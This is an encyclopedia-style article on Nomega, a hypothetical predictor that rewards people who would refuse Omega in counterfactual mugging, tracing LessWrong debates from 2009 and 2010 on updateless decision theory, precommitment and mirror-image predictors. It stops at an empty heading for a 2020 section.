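# Nomega: the predictor that rewards refusing a counterfactual mugging

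## Counterfactual mugging and the case for paying (2009)

Nomega is an imagined being that predicts people's choices perfectly and pays those who would refuse to pay Omega, another such predictor, in counterfactual mugging. Counterfactual mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and aims. The problem first appeared in March 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence, where most of the debate about it has taken place.

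Omega was already familiar on the site from an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave behind a second box holding $1,000. The million is either in the box or not when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet the players who take only the closed box end up rich. Cooperating with Omega is harder to justify in counterfactual mugging, because players who pay when asked lose $100 and get nothing back.

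### The problem

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines Omega telling someone that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the person $10,000, but only if they would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega never asks for the money when the coin lands heads, but it can still work out whether the person would have paid on tails.

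Several stipulations rule out easy answers. Omega is completely honest, so the person has no reason to suspect a swindle. The person knew nothing of the deal until after the toss. Omega will never come back, and handing over the money changes nothing else in the world. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of reality. Otherwise, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin might land both ways in different branches, and a payer could take comfort in thinking that another version of themselves was collecting the $10,000.

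Some readers objected that such a coin is not fair. A reply in the thread gave the example of the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi. Whether that digit is odd or even is a mathematical fact, the same in every branch, but two people who have not computed it can still bet on it at even odds. The coin is fair in the same sense, relative to what the person knew before Omega spoke.

Seen from before the toss, the choice is easy:

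| Rule | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when Omega asks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top row comes from 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, only the third column applies, and paying loses $100.

Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, had already thought of much the same idea, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. In von Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to those who would have given the beggar a penny.

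### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, given what the agent now knows. Someone who follows CDT and has just heard "tails" compares losing $100 with losing nothing. They leave out the $10,000 because nothing they can do now will bring it about, so they refuse to pay.

CDT evaluates actions given what the agent now knows, so it uses updated probabilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it observes anything, and updating means revising those probabilities afterwards. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The prior probability that the first ball drawn is red is 1/2. If it is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the probability that the next ball is red falls to 4/9. In Nesov's problem, the prior probability of heads is 1/2, and Omega's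 announcement reduces it to zero, so an agent that follows CDT gives no weight to heads when it chooses.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to the 1/2. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, published the first version in August 2009, and counterfactual mugging was its first worked example. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it, the best agent is the one with the best policy according to its prior. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do in every situation that might come up: "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" settles both kinds of morning at once. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

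Σ P(w) × U(π, w),

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of a world, and U(π, w) is what the policy earns there. With the two worlds of Nesov's problem this gives the table above, and the agent pays.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) presents the case as a short computer program, with the sides of the coin swapped. An AI starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends with $0 in one world and, assuming Omega predicts it correctly, $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 in both worlds, which is again $4,950 less on average.

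The agent still responds to evidence. The urn example is also Wei Dai's, and it was meant to show that the theory reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning where the situation calls for it. The best policy includes saying 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. But the agent never throws out a possible world when working out which policy is best.

Under the first version of UDT, an agent chose each act separately, and Wei Dai later found that this could go wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. The agent may settle on $10 because it expects that it would also have chosen $10 after the other result. Under the revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy instead, so it picks $20 for both results.

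A theory that depends this heavily on the prior needs a way to choose one. One candidate is the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions and halves the weight for each extra bit. A world that takes 100 bits to describe gets 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110.

### The argument from precommitment

Followers of CDT who hear of the deal early enough will want to precommit, that is, to bind themselves to paying before they know whether Omega will ask. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the signer forfeits $1,000 for refusing Omega. If the coin then lands tails, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so even a follower of CDT pays.

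"Early enough" means before the prediction, which may come well before the toss. In LessWrong's account, Omega takes a detailed scan of the agent at some moment. A follower of CDT who can commit before the scan will do so, because the commitment then causes a favourable prediction. After the scan they will decline, even if nobody has seen the coin yet, because they can no longer affect the prediction.

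But in Nesov's problem there was no warning and no contract. The main argument for paying is that this should make no difference. MBlume, a commenter, asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega told them it would have given them $10,000, except that it simulated asking them for $100 and they refused. Anyone who heard that would wish to be a person who pays. Before the toss, when both outcomes are equally likely, it is worth being such a person. MBlume concluded that "what would you do in this situation?" and "what would you like to precommit to doing in it?" should be the same question for a rational agent. A person who treats them as the same gets the benefit of every useful precommitment without having to foresee each situation.

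The wish alone does not justify paying. Another commenter swapped the sums, so that Omega says it would have given $100 to anyone willing to lose $10,000. Anyone who hears this would also, at that moment, wish they had been willing, but before the toss that policy has an expected value of −$4,950, so nobody should adopt it. The case for paying rests on the average over both outcomes, and it can be no better than the probabilities used to calculate that average.

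The case for paying does not require Omega to be a perfect predictor. If a policy of paying raises the chance of getting the $10,000 on heads by d, it gains 0.5 × $10,000 × d from heads and loses $50 from tails, on average. The policy gains more than it loses whenever d is more than one percentage point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, argued in the thread that any agent that refuses in situations like this will rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent that can edit its own code and expects such offers has a reason to make the edit now, because each future offer is worth $4,950 to a payer and nothing to a refuser. That July, Yudkowsky (2009) repeated the claim in *Timeless Decision Theory*, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He at first credited the problem to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a related scenario. He also conceded that he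 had no general theory that gave the answer "yes". His own timeless decision theory did not give it because, as Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an agent following the timeless theory does what it would have precommitted to given everything observed so far, which by then includes tails.

The argument from self-rewriting is a good reason to build an agent that pays, but a weaker reason to pay for someone who had never considered the problem before Omega appeared. One commenter calculated that, for such a person, becoming a payer on the spot costs $100 and brings in $4,950 times the chance of another such offer. It is therefore worthwhile only if that chance is above about 2%, and Nesov had stipulated that it is zero.

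### The coin has landed

Most of those who would refuse object at this point. As one commenter put it, precommitting is something one does beforehand, and Omega rewards a precommitment but asks for a commitment. The two sums differ because the person has since learned how the coin landed, and people are supposed to use what they learn. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, nearly everyone agrees that one should precommit given the chance, and the dispute is over what to do if one didn't.

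MBlume's single question does not settle that disagreement, because it doesn't specify whose knowledge to use in answering it. A commenter who had just heard "tails" would want to have precommitted to refusing. MBlume's own first rule had the same problem. It was to do whatever his past self would have precommitted to "given perfect knowledge", but he saw almost at once that such a past self would have known about the tails and kept the $100. The rule recommends paying only if the past self knows the terms of the deal but not the result of the toss. UDT stipulates that ignorance, which makes the theory consistent but is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a sensible person would take the result into account.

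Academic philosophers were debating a similar question at the time. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. A defender of CDT can apply this principle to Omega's offer and say that refusing was right, and that the agent's only misfortune was having had no chance to sign a contract. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggested rejecting it.

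Some commenters thought they could pay without taking a side. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, the person it is asking might be the simulation, and in that case paying causes a $10,000 reward outside the simulation. For someone who cares about the person outside, a 1 in 101 probability of being the simulation is enough to break even, so a follower of CDT could pay on those grounds. But one commenter replied that Omega need not simulate anybody. It might only check which decision theory the person follows and infer the answer from that. The person being asked then couldn't be a simulation, and the original disagreement would remain.

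### Where the two halves come from

Both sides agree that the refuser is $100 better off in the world where the coin fell tails, and that the payer is $4,950 better off averaged over the two worlds. The second figure depends on how the worlds are weighted. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, posted by cousin_it in 2010, acknowledges that it gives the heads-world and the tails-world equal weight by assumption. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, had asked where the two 0.5s came from. According to a caveat in the original thread, an agent built with a prior that leaves out the heads-world has no reason to pay, even under UDT.

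An agent that had not yet heard of Omega would have a prior covering far more than two worlds. In most of them, nobody cares how it would answer Omega, so paying and refusing earn the same and those worlds cancel out of the comparison. If the worlds that contain Omega's game have a combined weight of q, paying earns $4,950 × q more than refusing in expectation. This is positive however small q is, so leaving the other worlds out seems harmless.

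Nesov's calculation includes two worlds, and Omega is the only predictor in either. Leaving out other worlds is harmless as long as their effects on the choice between paying and refusing cancel out. A world in which someone else treats would-be payers differently from would-be refusers does not cancel out, and an updateless agent cannot ignore it merely because the agent has met Omega.

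## The comment that introduced No-mega, and the first replies

In the comments on Nesov's post, a LessWrong user called Caspian described a world of that kind and called it "the counterfactual anti-mugging". In it, a second trustworthy predictor, Nomega, turns up one day. Caspian spelled the name "No-mega", but later writers often drop the hyphen. Nomega describes counterfactual mugging to the person it visits, then works out what they would have done if they had never met Nomega and Omega had asked them for $100. Those who would have paid get nothing, and those who would have refused get $10,000.

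Nomega asks no questions and offers no choices. In Nesov's problem the person can hand over the money or keep it, but with Nomega the outcome depends entirely on how the person would behave in a meeting with Omega that need never take place. There is also no coin toss, so someone who would refuse Omega always gets the $10,000 when they meet Nomega, while someone who would pay gets it only half the time when they meet Omega.

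After describing the scenario, Caspian asked whether you would get the money and whether an ideal rationalist would. These questions are awkward for anyone persuaded by MBlume's point that a refuser who learns of the missed $10,000 will wish to have been a payer. By the same reasoning, a payer who meets Nomega will wish to have been a refuser.

Another reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a harsher version, the "counter-counterfactual mugging". The predictor scans people's brains, empties the bank account of anyone who has precommitted to paying, and gives $1 million to anyone who has made no commitment. Someone who would pay Omega when asked, but never committed to it beforehand, therefore still gets the $1 million. The same person would get nothing from Nomega, which bases its decision on what people would do.

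### Who thought of it

In a later reply in the thread, a commenter credits Caspian with the anti-mugging. People sometimes credit Gary Drescher instead, but a list of his LessWrong comments on a mirror of the site doesn't mention the idea.

The confusion may have started with counterfactual mugging itself, which Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* at first attributed to Drescher. In August 2009 Wei Dai pointed out that the problem was Nesov's and guessed that Yudkowsky had misremembered. Drescher then explained that section 6.3 of his book *Good and Real* discusses a "dual-simulation" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the player finds the large box empty and, Drescher argues, should still give up the $1,000. As in Nesov's problem, the player gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one they would have received if a random event had gone the other way. Drescher thought Nesov's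 version was better because it needs only one simulation and the person is simply told how the coin landed.

Neither scenario includes a being that rewards refusal, but someone who had seen Drescher's name attached to the mugging could easily have attached it to the anti-mugging too. This is conjecture, and nobody in the 2009 threads describes making that mistake.

### A box with a number on it

Caspian then describes a second scenario, which turns the puzzle into a calculation. A magic box has a number p written on it. When someone opens the box, Nomega comes out with probability p and hands out money as before. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays Nesov's game. The person can precommit before opening the box.

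Since Nomega asks for nothing, the only thing to settle is what to do if Omega asks for $100:

| Rule | Nomega comes out | Omega, heads | Omega, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $0 | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse Omega | +$10,000 | $0 | $0 |

A payer gains $4,950 on average when Omega comes out, so the rule of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars. The rule of refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better when

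4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

which means when p is below 4,950/14,950, or 99/299, about 33%. If the number on the box is 10%, paying is worth $4,455 and refusing $1,000. If it is 50%, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000.

A later commenter in the thread worked through the same example and got 9/29, about 31%. The method was right, but in converting the amounts to thousands of dollars, the commenter entered Omega's prize correctly as 10 and the $100 payment as −1 instead of −0.1. The correct figure gives 99/299, about 33%.

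The comparison works the same way outside the box example, even though the box always releases one predictor and most people expect never to meet either. If the chance of meeting Omega is a and the chance of meeting Nomega is b, paying is better when 4,950a > 10,000b, that is, when Nomega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. Someone who puts Omega at one in a billion and Nomega at one in a trillion should therefore be a payer, but should be a refuser if they put both at one in a trillion.

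If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing comes out well ahead with these payoffs. Omega pays on only half its tosses, so as long as both beings offer the same prize, the threshold stays below one half however little Omega asks for. With the stakes in Yudkowsky's version, $1,000 and $1,000,000, it is 0.4995. A rival that offers a larger prize can outweigh Omega at a much lower probability. With the earlier payoffs for Omega, the $1 million in the counter-counterfactual mugging would by itself outweigh Omega's offer if that being were about one two-hundredth as likely as Omega.

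An updateless agent that reads the number on the box does the calculation above, and it pays at 10% and refuses at 50%. So being updateless isn't enough to make an agent pay, but none of this refutes updateless decision theory.

It also complicates the argument from precommitment. Suppose the number is 50% and Omega comes out before the coin is tossed or the prediction is made. Nomega is no longer a possibility, so a follower of CDT who could sign a contract at this moment would commit to paying, for an expected gain of $4,950. Before opening the box, the same person would have committed to refusing. MBlume's question, "what would you like to precommit to doing?", therefore has two opposite answers, both given without knowing how the coin will land. UDT gives the earlier answer, which is to refuse, but a defender of paying can no longer simply say that one should do whatever one would have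 agreed to before the toss.

### What Nomega predicts

Yudkowsky replied that the result depends on whether Nomega predicts what he would do if he knew about Nomega or if he didn't. He would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about Nomega, so he would get the $10,000 only in the first case. The first sentence of his reply seems to be missing a "not", but the second makes his meaning clear.

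If Nomega judges people by what they would do without knowing about it, its prize goes to people who would refuse to pay even though paying seemed to them a good policy. Missing the prize is bad luck and hardly counts against the payer's reasoning, since any sensible behaviour would look bad if some unknown being penalized it.

The reply is weaker against someone who knows about Nomega. Caspian specified a person who had not *met* Nomega, but a person can hear of Nomega, or think of it unprompted, without meeting it. Anyone who had read the comment knew about Nomega in this way. An updateless agent with a universal prior takes Nomega into account from the start, because its prior gives some weight to worlds with Nomega in them. In the box example, the person can read the number. Once the person knows, Yudkowsky's distinction does not settle the question, and they have to compare the two probabilities.

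A late commenter drew a more general defence from Yudkowsky's reply, arguing that if UDT still wins when the agent knows about Nomega, then the choice of decision theory does not depend much on which superintelligences the agent will meet. That seems right about the theory, but it doesn't support the advice to pay Omega, which does depend on them.

The same commenter felt that Nomega was a kind of cheating but couldn't say why. They asked why, if Nomega is allowed, we shouldn't also allow "O-mega", who kills the family of anyone who isn't an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines a fair problem as one where an agent's payoff depends on its choices and policies, and never directly on the algorithm that produces them. Nomega's problem is fair by this definition because Nomega pays everyone who would refuse, whatever their reasons, while O-mega's is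 unfair because the penalty depends on how people reason.

In a later comment, which appears in *All of Caspian's Comments + Replies*, Caspian suggested a stricter criterion. The agent must know which thought experiment it is in, and the predictor may consider only what the agent would do, with that knowledge, in situations belonging to that experiment. Caspian used this to rule out a setup that penalizes people outside Newcomb's problem for what they would do in it. The original anti-mugging fails for the same reason, since Nomega predicts how the person would act in a different problem from the one they are in. The box example meets the criterion because Omega's request is one of the things that can happen after the lid opens, and the person who hears it has already seen the number. The complaint about cheating therefore has some force against the first half of Caspian's original comment,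 but it does not apply to the box example.

### "Exactly the situation I described"

Someone bluntly asked Caspian whether there was a point to all this. Caspian answered that a superintelligence could just as easily reward one kind of predicted behaviour as the other. The best precommitment therefore depends on which kind of superintelligence one expects to meet.

Nesov objected that one precommits to paying "in exactly the situation I described", not to giving $100 to anyone who asks for it. More generally, Nesov added, an agent can skip separate precommitments and compute each decision on the spot, as long as it does so in a way it would endorse on reflection.

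This is a good answer to a different worry, that a person who pays Omega will also pay any swindler with a similar story. It does not deal with Nomega, who asks for no money and awards its prize based only on what people would do in exactly the situation Nesov described. A person who commits to paying only in that situation still doesn't get the prize.

*Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that nothing else in reality will change whatever the person does. Nesov might point to this in reply, but it excludes a Nomega who is waiting nearby to reward a refusal, not one who appears in a world where Omega never came. Nesov can hardly dismiss such a world as irrelevant to someone facing Omega, because the $10,000 that justifies paying is also in a different world from the one where the person pays. An agent that computed its decision on the spot would still need to know which worlds to include in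 the computation.

Another commenter argued that what the person has seen settles that question. Omega and Nomega may be equally far-fetched beforehand, but once Omega has appeared, the chance that it exists is about 1, while the chance that Nomega exists is still close to zero. The commenter compared the case to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which an eccentric billionaire offers people money for intending to drink something that will make them ill. Nobody expects to meet the billionaire either, but the puzzle is about what to do once the offer has been made.

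This is correct as a claim about updated probabilities, but those probabilities also put the chance of heads at zero, which leaves no reason to pay. A later participant in the thread wrote that the agent chooses either by its old prior, which allows for both predictors, or by what it now knows, including that the coin landed tails. To get the answer "pay" regardless of how likely Nomega was, the agent has to take account of Omega's arrival but ignore the result of the toss, as if it had opened the box and were still waiting for the coin to land. The commenter gave no reason for preferring that standpoint.

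The comparison with Kavka suggests a more defensible reading, in which Omega's existence is one of the puzzle's terms. Whoever sets a puzzle may decide which worlds it contains, and Nesov's contains two, with Omega in both. The agent then pays without any selective updating. But the box is also a puzzle, and its terms include Nomega. Someone who really met Omega would have no author to fix the terms, and would have to decide which puzzle was more like their own situation.

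Caspian did not expect to meet either being and could not rule out fallible human counterparts of both, so decided to wait, "not precommitting either way".

Waiting makes sense for someone who may yet learn which kind of predictor is more common and will have a chance to commit afterwards. But Omega and Nomega reward what people would do, and an uncommitted person would still either pay or refuse. A follower of CDT who never commits to anything would refuse, and so would collect from Nomega and get nothing from Omega. If Caspian's remark that there could "just as easily" be a predictor of either type means that the two are equally likely, then with the sums in Caspian's own example, one should commit to refusing rather than stay neutral. To justify paying, someone would have to show that Omegas are at least about twice as common as Nomegas, and nobody in the 2009 exchange tried to.

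## The June 2010 debate: can anyone know which predictors are likelier?

In late June 2010 a commenter in LessWrong's open thread, probably cousin_it, reported getting Nesov to admit that he didn't know what he would do if the mugging happened to him in real life. The difficulty was that people who intend today to pay Omega will get nothing from Nomega, those who intend to refuse will get nothing from Omega, and nobody knows which predictor is more common in our universe. The commenter called the decision a "bead jar guess", the site's phrase for an estimate made without any evidence, such as the chance that the first bead out of an unfamiliar jar will be red.

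Caspian's box had a number written on it. The 2010 challenge was that the real world has no such number.

### Regret

The challenger concluded that no agent can rewrite itself so that it never "regrets its rationality", a phrase of Yudkowsky's. The standard example is in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where Omega has played 100 games and everyone who took both boxes found the large one empty. Those players have reason to wish they made decisions differently. The challenger also concluded that even reducing the regret would require people to state their priors more accurately than is humanly possible.

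The first conclusion is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because either policy will look like a mistake in some world if Omega and Nomega both have some chance of appearing. Fire insurance also looks like a mistake to someone whose house never burns down. The players who took both boxes have stronger grounds for complaint, because they could have worked out before the game that their way of choosing would cost them money. Someone who reads "10%" on Caspian's box, resolves to pay and then meets Nomega has only lost a good bet.

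It is enough to know whether Nomega is more or less than about half as likely as Omega, without knowing how likely either is. A very rough estimate would do if it put the odds at a thousand to one. But nobody has met either being, so there is no evidence for even a rough estimate. A mistake would at least cost little. If Omega has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing and Nomega has none, a policy of refusing costs about a two-thousandth of a cent on average.

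The challenger then noticed that the same trick works on Newcomb's problem, since one can invent a Nomega that rewards people who would take both boxes, and concluded, "Damn, this technique is too powerful!" But the technique is weaker in Newcomb's problem. Someone who has met Newcomb's predictor and fully updated on the meeting can still argue for taking one box, because the million depends on a prediction of the choice they are about to make. In counterfactual mugging, updating on the result of the toss removes the $10,000 from consideration. A rival predictor therefore weakens the case for one-boxing only for people who refuse to update, but they are also the main people with a reason to pay Omega.

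### What Omega would have to prove

Nesov first answered that counterfactual mugging is not a situation anyone meets in life. The puzzle's author sets its terms, and the player does not infer them from a surprising observation. For example, no observation could credibly establish that Omega is trustworthy. The challenger replied that people often present Newcomb's problem as something that could happen, with Omega's track record as evidence, and that a decision theory ought to work in real situations. The challenger added that CDT "works perfectly fine 'locally'" and that rival predictors pose no problem for it.

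Nesov then allowed that observations could be enough if they brought a person's beliefs into line with the puzzle. But one of the puzzle's terms is that there are no relevant Nomegas, so the observations would have to establish that too. The challenger thought such observations would come too late, because both predictors judge people by what they intended before observing anything. Nesov answered, as in 2009, that nobody has to decide in advance. He added that a precommitment is only a signal for onlookers who, unlike Omega and Nomega, can't follow someone's full reasoning. But Nomega will still predict whether that reasoning ends in paying or refusing.

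To settle the matter, the challenger treated the puzzle's terms as evidence and set up a test with two scenarios. In this test, the rival predictor is called Upsilon.

1. Omega appears and proves that it is trustworthy and that Upsilon does not exist. It then announces tails and asks for $100.
2. Upsilon appears and proves that Omega does not exist. It then rewards the person only if they would have refused in the first scenario.

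Both proofs can be sound because they concern different possible worlds. In the second scenario, Upsilon rewards someone who would refuse to pay Omega despite its proof, but gives nothing to someone who would pay because the proof convinced them. The person in the first scenario can therefore be certain that Upsilon is absent and still have to take its reward into account.

Nesov replied that Omega would have to prove that Upsilon *couldn't* exist, not just that it didn't. The challenger objected that a counterfactual world need not agree with the real one; if it had to, Omega couldn't have considered what happens on heads either, since the coin landed tails.

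Nesov accepted the comparison and based his answer on it. He argued that heads and tails occur in two slightly different worlds, and an updateless agent cares about both. If Upsilon exists in a third world, the agent cares about that one too, even though Upsilon is missing from the world where Omega is speaking. To reproduce the original puzzle, Omega has to show that Upsilon exists in none of the possible worlds, or in so few that they hardly count. The challenger restated this as requiring Omega to prove that "your prior made Upsilon less likely than Omega all along", and called it a very tall order.

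An agent may not have worked out everything its own prior implies, just as someone who knows the definition of pi has not worked out its billionth digit, so Omega could do the calculation and show the agent a proof. Nesov's updateless agent may use observations to resolve logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already accepts. If the proof is valid, Upsilon cannot honestly prove the reverse in the second scenario. The challenger conceded this, but wondered whether the problem would still make sense if Omega could tamper with someone's mind so that a false proof convinced them.

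This seems to be the right reply for a defender of UDT, but it has a serious drawback. It implies that Omega's arrival, a long record of correct predictions and a proof that no rival exists would together give the agent no reason to pay that it did not have before. The reply also fits badly with the version of the puzzle in which the coin is an uncomputed digit of pi, because Omega's announcement resolves a logical uncertainty there too. An agent that acted on every such answer would stop giving weight to the other result and keep its $100.

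In an exchange under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one participant raised the same difficulty by asking whether the agent learns that it is dealing with Omega, and not an "anti-Omega", before the meeting or only during it. If only during it, deciding to pay never had a positive expected value, because the agent had no reason beforehand to think Omega the likelier of the two, and by the time it knew, the coin had landed tails. The reply was that the correctness of a decision "doesn't depend on current time or current knowledge". In that case it must depend on the prior, and the participant was asking what could make a prior favour Omega.

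### Mirror-image predictors

Another commenter in the 2010 thread thought the prior posed no problem, because one should give as much probability to "Yes-mega", who rewards people who would pay, as to Nomega. The challenger asked about all the other mind-reading beings that might reward or punish people for arbitrary hypothetical choices, and how anyone could be sure that the total would favour Omega. The commenter proposed dealing with all of them at once.

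Take any predictor A that does X if it expects you to pay Omega and Y if it expects you to refuse. Its mirror image A\* does Y for payers and X for refusers. If u(X) and u(Y) are what those actions are worth to you, the pair contributes

- to paying: P(A)·u(X) + P(A\*)·u(Y)
- to refusing: P(A)·u(Y) + P(A\*)·u(X)

and the difference between the two is

[P(A) − P(A\*)] × [u(X) − u(Y)].

If A and A\* are equally likely, the first bracket is zero and the pair doesn't affect the decision, whatever X and Y are. The commenter wrote that the total expected payoff from such beings is zero, which isn't quite right. At one in a billion each, Nomega and Yes-mega add a thousandth of a cent to the expected payoff of payers and refusers alike. The argument still holds because it only requires the difference between paying and refusing to be zero.

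Yes-mega also appears in the 2009 thread under the name MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would get nothing from Nomega. MetaOmega makes a large difference to the sums. Suppose each predictor has the same small probability a:

| Predictors included | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | 4,950a | 0 |
| Omega and Nomega | 4,950a | 10,000a |
| Omega, Nomega and MetaOmega | 14,950a | 10,000a |

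With MetaOmega included, the 0.495 odds rule applies only to the excess of Nomegas over MetaOmegas, which makes it much easier for Omega to meet. But the table could continue past the third row. A fourth being, who pays the people MetaOmega doesn't, would put refusing ahead again, by 20,000a to 14,950a. Adding imaginary predictors one at a time can therefore give either answer, depending on when one stops. The commenter's method avoids this by adding them in pairs, but anyone who uses it must then explain why Omega isn't paired too.

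The explanation was that Omega's opposite would have to lie, introducing itself as Omega and reciting Omega's rules but then rewarding the people who refuse. Since the puzzle stipulates that Omega is trustworthy, such an impostor must be far less likely than the real Omega, so it doesn't cancel out the incentive to pay.

The challenger saw a weakness in this argument, because it also favors Nomega. If dishonest predictors get less weight than honest ones, a dishonest predictor can't fully cancel out its honest counterpart. Caspian stipulated that Nomega, like Omega, is honest. A being that gave Nomega's speech and then did the opposite would be lying, so it couldn't fully cancel out Nomega.

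The first of the commenter's two answers was that the original puzzle stipulates only Omega's honesty, so the discount applies only to Omega's double. But that assurance holds at the moment of the meeting. An updateless agent weighs the predictors using what it knew before any meeting, when it had no such assurance about any of them.

The second answer covered the case in which all superintelligences are trustworthy. A mirror image would then reverse both its behaviour and its description of that behaviour, so both members of each pair would be honest. Omega's double would say, truthfully, that it rewards people who would refuse to give money *to it*. The commenter argued that this has no bearing on whether to pay Omega, so Omega still has no counterpart to offset it. The challenger pointed out that the commenter had invented the double to respond in the opposite way to people's willingness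 to pay the original Omega, and that it no longer did so. The commenter replied that this depended on Omega's use of "I" and "me", and that if Omega referred to itself by name there would be a third definition of a mirror image. The challenger then doubted that there was a proof of anything and suggested continuing by email.

The doubt was justified. A double that honestly referred to Omega by name and rewarded people who would refuse to pay Omega would be a kind of Nomega. If this double were as likely as Omega and exactly reversed Omega's payoffs, the two would cancel out, as other predictors and their opposites do, and neither paying nor refusing would be better. The argument favours paying only under a definition that gives Nomega a relevant opposite and Omega none, and the commenter offered no independent reason for choosing that definition.

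### Unequal stakes

Even with the definition settled, someone has to show that the members of each pair are equally likely. The commenter cited the lack of evidence either way and the universal prior, under which being approached by a predictor is "about as likely" as being approached by its opposite. But "about" may not be close enough. The commenter half conceded this, admitting some unease that tiny probabilities might dominate everything once the symmetry broke, "especially when the stakes are high".

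In the counter-counterfactual mugging from 2009, a small difference in probability between the predictor and its mirror image could cancel the advantage of committing to pay Omega. The predictor empties the bank account of anyone who commits to paying and gives $1 million to anyone who stays uncommitted, a difference of $1,020,000 for someone with $20,000 in the bank. An equally likely mirror image would cancel that difference completely. If the mirror image is less likely, the gap between the two probabilities only has to reach about half a percent of Omega's own probability to wipe out the $4,950 advantage of committing to pay over staying uncommitted and refusing. If the predictor offered only a $10,000 prize and no penalty, the gap would have to be almost half of Omega's probability. MetaOmega can't take the place of a missing mirror image, because at $10,000 each, it would take 102 MetaOmegas,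 each as likely as the predictor, to balance it.

It isn't clear what the mirror image would be. The predictor's rule covers people who have committed to paying and people who have made no commitment, but not people who have committed to refusing. With three groups, swapping the two rewards no longer defines a single opposite. One could make the groups equal on average by assuming that every way of assigning the rewards to them is equally likely, but that is a stronger assumption than the one the commenter had trouble defending.

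The person who proposed this scenario had asked how anyone could judge how likely such games are without favouring the ones people had happened to think of, and feared that "this way madness lies". Someone replied that it was "not exactly madness, but Pascal's wager".

### Contrary gods

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God, because believers give up little and, if God exists, gain an infinite reward. Denis Diderot answered that an imam could reason the same way. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Martin gave this many-gods objection a form very close to Nomega. He imagined a "perverse master" who punishes everyone who believes in any supernatural being, including the master himself, and rewards those who believe in none.

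A commenter in June 2010 liked Nomega because of this resemblance, and concluded that people shouldn't plan their lives around imagined godlike beings. The comparison is good for someone who has met no predictors. Omega's offer is a reason for them to become a payer only if Omega is likelier than its opposites, and thinking of Omega first doesn't make it likelier.

The comparison fails because the rewards differ in size. Any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so when two gods offer infinite rewards for opposite conduct, the usual calculation gives infinity for both choices, regardless of which god is likelier. Omega and Nomega offer only $10,000, so the right choice depends on which of them is likelier.

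Pascal's wager also differs from the mugging in that the believer gives up some pleasures whether or not God exists, and a sceptic can reasonably refuse to do so for a remote possibility. Someone disposed to pay Omega loses nothing unless Omega appears. The improbability of both Omega and Nomega is therefore no argument for refusing or for paying.

In the 2009 thread, a defender of the puzzle rejected the comparison with Pascal for another reason, arguing that Pascal has to guess how a capricious being will behave, while Omega has explained its rules and is known to be honest. This is a real difference, but it relies on what the person learned at the meeting, and the case for paying cannot rely on that. The June 2010 commenter similarly planned to deal with godlike beings as they appeared and to assume that only the kinds already seen existed. The commenter admitted that this left an opening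 for "the first godlike huckster" with a decent exclusive deal. The plan is also a policy, so Nomega could read it in advance.

Human predictors are easier to judge. The inventor of the counter-counterfactual mugging suggested that these games are really interesting because of friendship, since people like to have friends who would give them $1,000 in an emergency and who expect the same in return. Everyone has some experience of how often others reward or punish that kind of reliability, so the odds are more than a bead jar guess. But someone replied that friends may really find their positions reversed one day. The person who helps can therefore hope for something back in this world, and Omega's request was hard to justify because it offered no such return.

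A later LessWrong discussion, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, returned to the question of odds. One reply said that people normally specify the agent's prior as part of the thought experiment, but that an agent with a broad prior, such as the universal one, would pay because muggers are likelier to exist than anti-muggers. The person who had asked was surprised that so many people said UDT pays without mentioning this condition, which nobody in the June 2010 thread had managed to establish.

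## The 2020 argument that an updateless agent would refuse, and its critics

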